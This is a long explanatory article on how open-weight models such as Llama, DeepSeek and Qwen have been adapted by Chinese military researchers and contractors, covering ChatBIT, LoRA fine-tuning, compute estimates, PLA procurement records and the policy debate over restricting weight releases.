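# Open-weight models as starting points for rival states' military and frontier AI programs

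## What it means to build on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta publishes such models under the name Llama, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Other developers, such as Anthropic, sell access to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

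Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people it may never have had in mind can use the model. In 2024 Chinese military researchers described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model. By 2026 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, was publishing tenders (requests to supply a product or service) for systems that use DeepSeek and Qwen. Competing laboratories have also used open releases to try to catch up with the most capable models. How much any of them gained, and whether they would have fallen behind without the releases, is disputed. To judge that dispute, readers need to know what a downloader gets and what it still lacks.

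### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of arithmetic operations that use numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one node of the network acts on another, and people in the field use the two terms almost interchangeably. Training software, not a programmer, sets the values by repeatedly comparing the model's outputs with examples and adjusting the weights to reduce the error.

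Training produces a file of weights, sometimes a very big one. In November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is about 1.56 terabytes, the Vietnamese news site CafeF reported in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Many personal computers cannot store that much.

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) examined the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can change the model in ways its developer never planned, for instance by continuing its training on their own examples, and they can remove its safeguards the same way. They can also run it on their own machines without sending anything to the developer. This may matter most to an army, because a model on an isolated network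 can process classified documents that no officer could send to a foreign company's service, and the developer cannot detect this use.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can take a model down, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has kept a copy can go on using it or post it elsewhere, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. Licence terms also give developers little control over how a model is used. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the alleged Chinese military use of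 its models as a sign that such terms are hard to enforce.

Most developers who publish a model's weights withhold the training data and often much of the training code, so open-weight models are usually not fully open-source. A downloader can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or see exactly how its developers made it. The missing data and code matter little to someone who wants a working tool, but much more to someone trying to build a better model.

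### The stages of making a model, and where a newcomer can join

A developer first designs the model's architecture, meaning the layout of the network and how information flows through it, and collects and cleans the training data.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns language and a broad range of information from very large amounts of general text, and often from images or audio. This is the expensive stage. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

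Post-training turns the pretrained model into one that follows instructions, reasons in steps or does a specialized task. Developers show it good answers to imitate, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as a correct sum. This stage takes less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of human labour. In the last stage, deployment, engineers connect the model to an interface, to search tools or databases, and to filters. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, the system that OpenAI built around the model GPT-5.

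A project that starts from released weights skips at least the pretraining stage. Some releases have only been pretrained. In November 2026, for example, the Chinese company Baidu published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, a pretrained model not yet fit for conversation, for developers who want to do the post-training themselves. Other releases have already been post-trained, so a project can adapt them further or simply install them.

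The newcomer still needs data and computing power. The data must include examples of the task, which may be scarce or secret if the task is military. The computing power needed depends almost entirely on the size of the base model. Small models run on ordinary equipment. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the earlier Kimi K3 are much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters each. CafeF mentions a server with about eight Nvidia cards for K3.1 Pro, while *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites Moonshot's own guidance for K3, which recommends 64 or more accelerators (chips built for AI work). The lower figure is probably for getting such a model to run at all, and the higher one for serving it to many users at a decent speed.

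Skill is a further requirement. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models demand so much expertise and hardware that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them. This somewhat reduces the risk from lone criminals, but does very little to reduce the risk from national armies. The final requirement is integration, because even a model that does well on tests is of no use to a command post until someone has connected it to the maps, messages and databases the staff use and checked that it can be trusted with them.

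Even so, NTIA found that adapting a model typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one, and expected the gap to widen. But recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, according to Bengio and colleagues. A project that starts from a model that has only been pretrained skips the most expensive stage, but it still has to do the later work that has recently made much of the difference between good models and the best ones.

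### Fine-tuning, distillation and derivatives

Suppose a town's parking office wants a program that drafts replies to letters of complaint. It downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on 2,000 old letters and the staff's replies. This is called fine-tuning, which means post-training on a comparatively small set of examples for a particular use. The new model is a derivative of the downloaded one because the training started with that model's parameters and adjusted them.

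If the old replies were bad, the office could instead send the 2,000 letters to a stronger model, perhaps a closed one that it pays to use, and train its downloaded model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is the teacher and the downloaded model the student. The student is still a derivative of the model the office downloaded, not of the teacher, whose parameters the office has never seen.

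A neighbouring town might instead read a published description of the downloaded model's architecture and train a network of the same design from random starting values. The resulting model uses someone else's design but is not a derivative of any other model, and the town pays for all of the pretraining.

Real projects mix these routes. SEA-LION v4, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages, is a plain derivative built on a Qwen base, as People's Daily reported in *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher to further train existing Llama and Qwen models. Describing a model as "built on Llama" can therefore leave out the source of most of its useful ability, so analysts have to weigh each contribution separately.

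Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can require little data. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. They also note that distillation needs an existing model to learn from, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best ones of the day.

### A working tool or a rival to the best models

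Military units and aspiring frontier labs may both start from open weights, but for different purposes. A military unit usually wants a tool for a particular task, such as sorting intelligence reports, translating intercepted messages or running a simulated exercise. An aspiring frontier lab wants to train models whose general capability is at or near the highest of any at the time.

The military unit can use a year-old base model if it handles the right language, fits the available hardware and runs without an outside connection. Fine-tuning can also close some of the gap with newer models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that, in every size class, the best versions outside developers have made from official releases repeatedly match or beat the originals. The advantage is greatest for small models, which are also the ones a unit with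 limited equipment can run.

The same comparison is less encouraging for an aspiring frontier lab, because the advantage of starting from released weights shrinks as models grow. At best, a released base model brings the lab to a level another developer has already reached. To go further, it needs many chips, data, and an understanding of how to design and train the next model. Weights convey only part of that understanding, though the technical papers released with many models convey more. A lab may therefore learn a lot from an open release without using its weights.

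A single program could be both military and frontier. In a post published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA and China's security ministry. Most of the documented military projects, however, are not frontier programs, and evidence about one kind of program is of little use in judging the other.

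### Two opposing claims

Restriction advocates want to limit or stop the release of general-purpose weights because rivals gain from it. They argue that a general-purpose model is a foundation for almost anything, including military work, and that a rival who can download one does not have to pay or wait for it.

*Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, describes how the release of an American model's weights can help a rival country. The rival's developers can build on the model and put the money they save into products, and its government can redirect subsidies to training specialists or to other technologies. Its armed forces get a cheap model that works where networks are poor. The release also weakens American export controls on advanced chips, since the rival avoids a training run that would have required many of them. No one can recall the weights, so a government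 that later finds the release was a mistake has no remedy.

In 2024, NTIA found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted, as restriction advocates conclude, or that they never would be. It also said the added effect of open models on rivals' military research was unknown.

Opponents of restriction reply that rivals had other options. A state that could not download Llama could have used another country's open-weight model, trained a smaller one of its own, bought access to a closed model through a front company, or trained a model on a closed model's answers. A release therefore benefits the rival only by the released model's advantage over the best substitute, which may be small. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hacking groups linked to foreign states that were using its closed models, and NTIA remarked that adversaries might therefore use closed models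 even when open ones are available.

The opponents add that a rival who builds on open weights usually starts with a model that is behind the best. A 2024 study by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, estimated that open-weight models lagged by roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year.

The strength of these two replies varies by case. The lag is a serious obstacle for a laboratory that wants to lead, but hardly one for a unit that wants its reports sorted. The strength of the argument from substitutes depends on the date. In 2024, NTIA could still write that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, which left a rival with few equivalents. Two years later, a rival could choose from strong Chinese models. Small savings can also accumulate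 over many releases, as Bengio and colleagues note about risk in general. Each case requires an estimate of the speed-up, meaning how much sooner a program reached a given capability than it would have without the open model.

### From Llama to the Chinese models of 2026

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, but copies were circulating freely within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July as an open download. For the next year or so, American models and Mistral's were the obvious ones to build on, and the early Chinese military work on Llama dates from this period.

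The balance then shifted. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's closed model o1 on several benchmarks. By August 2025 an Alibaba Qwen model ranked first among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, and OpenAI had released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind one closed model each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

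By the summer of 2026, part of the debate in Washington had shifted to whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which American officials were considering, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website against such restrictions. Amodei, whose company did not sign, also opposed a ban and instead wanted tighter controls on chips and large-scale distillation. Both sides have a financial interest, because Anthropic sells closed models, while Microsoft and Nvidia sell the cloud services and chips that open models run on.

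Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November 2026. Most of its published scores come from Moonshot itself. In an independent test of office and security tasks that month, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 still led, completing 12% of tasks against 5.4% for DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba promised in August to release the weights of its top model, Qwen3.8-Max, but OhmyNews reported in *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* that the preview of its successor, Qwen4-Max, was available only by subscription and that Alibaba had announced no plan to open it.

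## How Chinese military researchers adapted Llama

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama. Dawn republished the article in full as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Also on 1 November, the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, published Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), which describes the tool and Chinese studies of radar jamming, simulated troops and policing. Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to adapt open models for military use.

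Almost all of this evidence comes from papers the researchers published in Chinese journals and conference proceedings. The PLA probably doesn't publish its most sensitive work, so the papers may understate what its units were doing. The published projects may also have worked less well than reported, since the researchers chose their own tests.

### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) presented ChatBIT in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University of China, and two at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's leading research body. The paper lists only one grant, from Beijing's municipal natural science foundation, which suggests a modest academic project rather than a large weapons program.

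The researchers wanted help with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news and official websites and is unrelated to open-source software. They found that existing language models hallucinated (made up plausible falsehoods) too often for analysts to rely on them. So they collected about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects from the internet and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters.

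Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers adapted. Dawn's copy of the Reuters article names Llama 2 13B, as does *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, which also relies on Reuters, gives the name as Llama-13B. Cheung says the model belongs to the Llama 2 family but describes the training of the first Llama and cites the paper that introduced it. Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", the name and spelling Meta used for its first release. The base model was therefore most likely the first Llama, although Zhang and colleagues may have used the name loosely.

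*ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, reports that Meta licensed the first Llama for research use only. If ChatBIT is based on that model, its developers may well have started from one of the copies that leaked in 2023. In that case, the project would not have depended on Meta's later decision to offer Llama 2 as an open download.

The first Llama was also an old model by June 2024, when the ChatBIT paper came out. Meta had already released two newer generations. *LLaMA* (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version, trained only on public data, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model more than ten times its size.

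ChatBIT was a prototype that its developers had trained and tested. Cheung reports that the AMS researchers considered it ready for answering military questions, analysing situations and supporting operations. But Reuters found nothing in the paper about whether anyone had put it into service, and could not confirm its capabilities. Its developers wrote in 2024 that they planned to explore its use in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

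### What the tests measured

The team compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that American university researchers and their partners had made from Llama the year before. They used BLEU and ROUGE, two families of measures that count the wording a model's answer shares with a reference answer.

BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, calculates what share of the one-word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares by taking their geometric mean and lowers the score of answers that are too short. ROUGE, which comes from research on summaries, mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same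 order, even if other words come in between.

Suppose the reference answer is "The laboratory develops drones for the army", and a model answers "The laboratory develops drones for the navy". Six of the seven words match, so the answer gets 86 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, 83 on ROUGE-2 and 81 on BLEU, even though it is wrong. Another model correctly answers "It builds unmanned aircraft for soldiers", but gets 14 on ROUGE-1 because it shares only the word "for" with the reference.

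ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. (The scale must run to 100, because gaps this large are impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.) Zhang and colleagues concluded that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information on military subjects, but the scores only weakly support that. The team had set out to reduce hallucination, and the army and navy example shows that a measure of shared wording can hardly detect it.

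Vicuna was also a weak baseline because it had no special training on military questions. ChatBIT was trained on 100,000 military dialogues and could have learned the usual phrasing of the answers, which would raise its scores on both measures. Its advantage was even greater if the test questions came from the same collection as the training data, as is common. Given this advantage, a lead of two or three points is rather small.

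Cheung also describes some examples from the paper. When the researchers asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT fully and accurately described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna got it wrong. When they asked how two Chinese metrics for evaluating weapons systems are related, ChatBIT answered in depth and Vicuna superficially. These examples are closer to what an analyst needs than the BLEU scores are. But the researchers chose them, and a few good answers are not enough to estimate how often ChatBIT gives false ones.

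### The claim of 90 per cent of GPT-4

Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* that ChatBIT "allegedly" performs at around 90% of the level of GPT-4, which was then one of OpenAI's best models. The figure comes from a claim about Vicuna, which its makers had compared with a model other than GPT-4.

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) introduced the chatbot of the same name. The team used GPT-4 to write 80 questions in eight categories, such as roleplay, mathematics and estimation, and collected answers from five chatbots. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs and scored each out of 10. Vicuna got 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The ChatGPT version tested ran on an older, weaker model than GPT-4. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and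 mathematics.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly achieved roughly 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance, but GPT-4 was the judge in that test, not one of the models being compared. Reuters wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as "ChatGPT-4", and added that the researchers had not explained how they defined performance. The Tom's Hardware headline then applied the 90 per cent figure to ChatBIT itself.

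Even the original figure does not apply to ChatBIT, because the two models were tested differently. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers to general questions for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, while the Chinese team counted shared words in answers to military questions. Adding a lead on one of these tests to a score on the other does not give a percentage of GPT-4's performance.

### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

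The ChatBIT team probably adapted Llama using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), since Cheung cites the ChatBIT paper when describing how Chinese researchers used LoRA on Llama. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, and for each one the training software also has to store several other numbers, such as running averages of recent changes. This takes far more memory than running the model does. LoRA avoids most of the extra storage.

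LoRA leaves the original matrix, W0, exactly as it was and adds a correction to it:

W = W0 + BA

B and A are much smaller matrices. If W0 has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W0, so the software can add the two. The researchers choose r, called the rank, and keep it small. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8. Training changes only B and A. It usually starts with every number in B at zero, which makes BA zero, so the model at first behaves just as it did before.

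Together, B and A contain r × (n_in + n_out) numbers. A typical matrix in the 13-billion-parameter Llama is 5,120 by 5,120, so it contains 26,214,400 numbers. At rank 8, the two small matrices contain 8 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 per cent as many as the original.

In exchange, the researchers give up the ability to change each of the 26 million numbers independently and can only shift the whole matrix along eight directions determined by training. This is enough for many purposes, apparently because a model already trained on a language needs only a fairly simple change to answer in a new style or on a narrower range of subjects. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports results as good as or better than those of full fine-tuning on four models. With GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000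 and the memory needed to a third. After training, engineers can permanently add BA to W0, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

This lets a small military laboratory work with fewer chips and keep a single copy of the base model, with a small correction stored for each task, perhaps one for intelligence reports and another for maintenance manuals. Cheung also describes quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits with little loss of performance. Thirteen billion parameters take up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 6.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. According to Cheung, PLA experts were especially interested in models light enough for front-line equipment.

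LoRA saves much more memory than computation, though, because every training example must still pass through the whole network, including the parts that training doesn't change.

### What the base supplied

Researchers usually estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of 6 covers a forward and a backward pass, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. In the forward pass the model makes its prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. In the backward pass the software works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four. (LoRA skips some of the backward pass, which can save up to about a third of the total.)

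Meta trained its first 13-billion-parameter Llama on about 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10^22 operations. The ChatBIT team had 100,000 dialogues. Assuming these averaged 500 tokens each, the set came to 50 million tokens, and one pass through it took 6 × 13 billion × 50 million, or about 3.9 × 10^18 operations, roughly 1/20,000 of the pretraining compute.

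If the dialogues were four times as long as assumed and the team trained on them three times, the ratio would fall to about 1,700. If the base model was Llama 2 after all, the ratio would double, because Meta trained that model on about 2 trillion tokens. In each case, Meta did almost all of the computation that went into the ChatBIT team's model.

The ratio of 20,000 can be checked against a real project, Vicuna. According to LMSYS, pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama took 135,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). The Vicuna team fine-tuned it on about 70,000 conversations using eight Nvidia A100 chips for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. Pretraining therefore took about 700 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning. This is well below 20,000, probably because the conversations were longer, the team went through them more than once, and small training runs use chips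 less efficiently.

Vicuna's training cost around $300. A rough estimate at the same hourly price puts the pretraining of its base model at a little over $200,000. This excludes failed experiments, the preparation of a trillion tokens of text, salaries and the difficulty of getting enough chips, which together may well have cost more than the training run. Still, the pretraining cost that the ChatBIT team avoided was many times its own costs, though tiny compared with a defence budget.

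The ratio measures only the computation saved by starting from Llama. Fine-tuning a model that answers every question about American laboratories wrongly takes as many operations as fine-tuning one that answers them correctly. The ratio also counts every token equally, regardless of its use to the PLA. Much of what Llama learned in pretraining is of no interest to an intelligence analyst, and Cheung reports that Chinese researchers complained about how little Chinese text and military material it was trained on. The 50 million tokens of dialogue added very little to the total, but they were relevant to the tool's intended job.

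Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, thought the small dataset showed that ChatBIT did not amount to much. In the article that Dawn carried, she called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the researchers had really achieved. So few examples cannot teach a model much that it does not already know, but they can make a model that someone else has pretrained much more useful. Vicuna was fine-tuned on fewer, and GPT-4 still gave it 694 points against 513 for the Llama model it came from. Pineau's remark is therefore a reason to doubt that ChatBIT was powerful, but it does little to challenge the idea that its developers owed most of it to Meta.

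### Jamming, simulated forces and policing

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned group that builds combat aircraft, tried using Llama 2 for self-defence jamming, in which an aircraft sends out signals to confuse an enemy's radar. According to Cheung, Llama 2 handled the strategic level and chose the settings for disrupting the radar, while a reinforcement learning agent made rapid adjustments as the simulated enemy manoeuvred. Such an agent is a program that learns by trial and error to get a higher score. The division makes sense because a language model can draw on general knowledge but is slow to answer, while a small agent reacts quickly but is limited to what it learned in training.

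In a simulation, the combination raised the agent's reward score by approximately 25–31 percent. The simulation's designers set the scoring, and by their measure the agent jammed more successfully and wasted fewer actions. The increase does not mean that 30 percent more aircraft would survive, since real opponents change their tactics and equipment in ways that a simulation may leave out.

Chen's South China Morning Post article, *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI*, made the work sound closer to battlefield use. Chen wrote that the model could command a drone to attack enemy radar, that test results suggested it made better decisions than experienced human experts, and that this was the first publicly disclosed research to apply large language models directly to weapons. But the improvement Cheung reports came from a simulation, not from a drone in flight. Chen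 names the Chengdu Aircraft Design Institute, part of AVIC, and Northwestern Polytechnical University as the institutions behind the project.

The AVIC team may also have altered Llama 2 itself. Cheung cites the team's paper when describing direct preference optimization, a form of post-training in which researchers show a model pairs of better and worse answers and adjust its parameters to favour the better ones. If the team applied this method to Llama 2, the jamming model was a derivative of Llama 2, as ChatBIT was of its own base model, and not just a system that included an unchanged Llama 2.

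In an August 2024 conference paper, researchers at an institute of China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), a state arms manufacturer under American sanctions, considered how models such as Llama 2 could direct computer-generated forces. These are the simulated troops and vehicles that officers practise against in training exercises. They often follow fixed rules, and people learn to predict them. In the NORINCO design, the language model would take in the terrain, the enemy's movements and the threats, choose a course of action that fits the mission, and give the simulated units varied scripts for carrying it out together. A figure in the paper shows a training loop for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is more than five times the size of ChatBIT's base model.

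Cheung gives no test result for the NORINCO work and says only that it could improve the PLA's training. The work is best understood as a research design for a simulation. Such a tool could still be useful sooner than a jamming system, because a mistake in an exercise does little harm and an instructor can correct it.

The policing studies are about domestic security rather than the armed forces. The researchers expected a Llama-based model to extract important details from police reports, summarise incidents and sort them by type, leaving officers more time for emergencies. It could also combine social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records to suggest where police should go first. One paper draws on the experience of police in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

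Cheung describes the benefits of Llama-based models for policing as theoretical and says that researchers were still studying how to introduce the techniques, in Yueqing for instance. A heading in the analysis calls the models "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but the text below it supports at most a local pilot, and the electronic warfare it refers to is the AVIC simulation.

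Cheung also reports, citing one of the policing papers, that Chinese researchers built training data from classified documents and real-time operational data. This would be important if it were true of a military model, since secret data is the one input that outsiders can't supply. However, the ChatBIT team collected its dialogues on the open internet.

Evidence of adoption came later and is less specific about the models. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged that the PLA had likely bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used both open and proprietary models, some of them foreign, to develop intelligence tools. DeepSeek's models were also available by then, so the finding does not show that any Llama derivative from 2024 went into service.

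### Meta's response

Meta's terms prohibited all of the military projects. The terms, as quoted by Dawn, banned use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and for developing weapons. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and contrary to this policy.

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions on the use of Llama "paper tigers". Meta could do little more than say that the PLA's use of the model was unauthorized, since a Chinese court is very unlikely to rule against the PLA on Meta's behalf. Meta could at least find out about this breach afterwards, because the researchers published their work and named the model.

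A Meta spokesperson also argued that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated" American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI. The model was outdated, as the dates show, but it was not the only one, since the AVIC and NORINCO researchers worked with Llama 2. China's total investment also does not show that a particular team in Beijing had access to an equally good model. That depends on which other base models were available at the time.

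Within days of the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let the American government use Llama for the kind of work its terms forbade. Clegg (2024), the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was now available to US agencies working on defence and national security and to the companies that support them, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using it to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. The ChatBIT researchers had also fine-tuned Llama, but had named planning only as something to explore later.

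Clegg did not mention ChatBIT. He argued that the world would probably settle on a common standard for open models whether or not the United States took part, and that an American standard would be better for everyone than a Chinese one. Meyer (2024), in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, a Fortune newsletter, also saw the decision as part of the contest over open models. Meta's change of policy also corrected an imbalance, because the ban on all military use had mainly restrained those who respect its licences, such as American defence contractors, and had not stopped the researchers in China.

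## The Chinese military's move to DeepSeek, Qwen and other domestic open models

In October 2024, a few weeks before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the PLA published a notice seeking an AI model to run on a military office network. The PLA wanted GLM, a family of models from the Beijing company Zhipu, in a form that could be adapted for local use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that two committees of the US House of Representatives cited the notice in November 2026, along with later notices that name DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese models.

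Procurement records differ as evidence from the research papers on Llama. Buyers have less reason than researchers to exaggerate what a product can do, but their notices describe purchases and rarely report results. A tender or a request for suppliers' comments shows only what the buyer wants, while a contract award shows that the buyer has chosen a supplier. A pilot shows that somebody has tried the system, and confirming use requires a credible account of people relying on it in their work. Most of the public evidence about the PLA and language models consists of tenders and requests for comments.

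### How a model gets onto a closed network

Suppose a headquarters wants a tool that answers staff officers' questions about foreign units. It publishes a procurement notice that names a model family, perhaps DeepSeek, and requires everything to run offline. The winning company downloads the weights over an ordinary internet connection, checks the files and carries them to the closed network on a disk.

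The contractor also has to supply the servers. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. If each chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, it needs at least 11 chips to hold the weights, and more to leave room for the officers' questions and documents. A unit that can't afford this has to choose a smaller model.

The model does not yet have any information from the headquarters' own files. A patent from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the arms manufacturer NORINCO, shows two ways to connect a model to such data. According to Haver, the academy filed the patent in October 2024, and its design starts from ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. First, military specialists check and supplement a set of example instructions, and engineers fine-tune the model on them with a method similar to LoRA. Second, the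 engineers build a searchable store of the latest intelligence and use it to help generate the model's inputs.

The second technique is usually called retrieval. When an officer asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the store and adds them to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In August 2024, *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, wrote that a model can draw only on its training data and cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. Retrieval partly solves this problem. It also keeps most secrets out of the weights. Engineers can delete a document from the store in seconds, but they can't reliably remove it from a model trained on it.

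Last, the contractor connects the model to an application. The NORINCO patent does this with templates that specify the model's role, task, context, data and answer format. One template gives it the role of an open-source intelligence analyst, and another that of an adviser to a commander. The patent shows that the academy had worked out a design in some detail, but not that anyone had built it.

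DeepSeek, the model's developer, has no part in any of these steps and need not sign a contract, receive payment or know that the headquarters exists. Most of the money goes to whoever supplies the servers and does the installation.

### Contractors used Chinese models before DeepSeek's rise

The PLA and its suppliers switched from Llama to Chinese models gradually. DataExa, a Xiamen company whose clients include several PLA commands, announced its Tianji "military large model" in 2023. It had developed the product on a platform that offered ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an open model from an international research project. Haver found that a promotional video from November 2023 showed ChatGLM running the intelligence chatbot. In September 2024, the company filed a patent application for fine-tuning a military model with Qwen as the base.

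Military researchers mixed foreign and domestic models for just as long. A December 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Sciences, where two of ChatBIT's authors worked, describes a tool that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. It refers to two foreign models, Llama and BLOOM, and three Chinese ones, ChatGLM, Qwen and a model from Baichuan. Contractors like DataExa could swap one base model for another, and much of what an engineer learned by fine-tuning Llama would carry over to Qwen.

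### The 2025 records

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 the following month. The first PLA or defence-industry procurement document to mention the company appeared in February 2025. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek in such documents, mostly from March to May, and significantly more than to ChatGLM or Qwen. A single document could contain several of these references. Haver concluded that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly, but the records did not show whether it was using them for intelligence.

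Haver considered three purchases of generative AI for intelligence likely, but only one is known to have gone further than the buyer's request. The one that did was a November 2024 tender for a system to detect early signs of infectious disease, in which a Beijing company, Zhongke Wenge, placed first. In August 2024 a research institute of the state shipbuilding company had put out a tender for document-processing tools, and in April 2025 a military or defence-industry buyer announced that it wanted a service to collect, translate and analyse internet data with a large model. Haver listed another fifteen projects as plausible but unconfirmed because the documents gave too little detail.

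The shipbuilding institute's tender specified an "OpenAI interface". Haver took this as a sign that the institute was likely seeking OpenAI's technology, but the term could also refer to the request format that OpenAI introduced. Software for running open-weight models often accepts that format, so a buyer can ask for such an interface and connect it to a Chinese model.

TRS, a Chinese data company, stated in its 2024 annual report that it had built its Tuotian model on a DeepSeek model, and that customers for Tuotian's open-source intelligence version included "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. In March 2025 it announced that it had added R1. A vendor's account of a delivery is better evidence than a tender, although TRS has an obvious reason to make its product sound important. TRS earned 25 million yuan (about $3.4 million) from its whole open-source intelligence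 business in 2024, so the military cannot have spent much on this tool.

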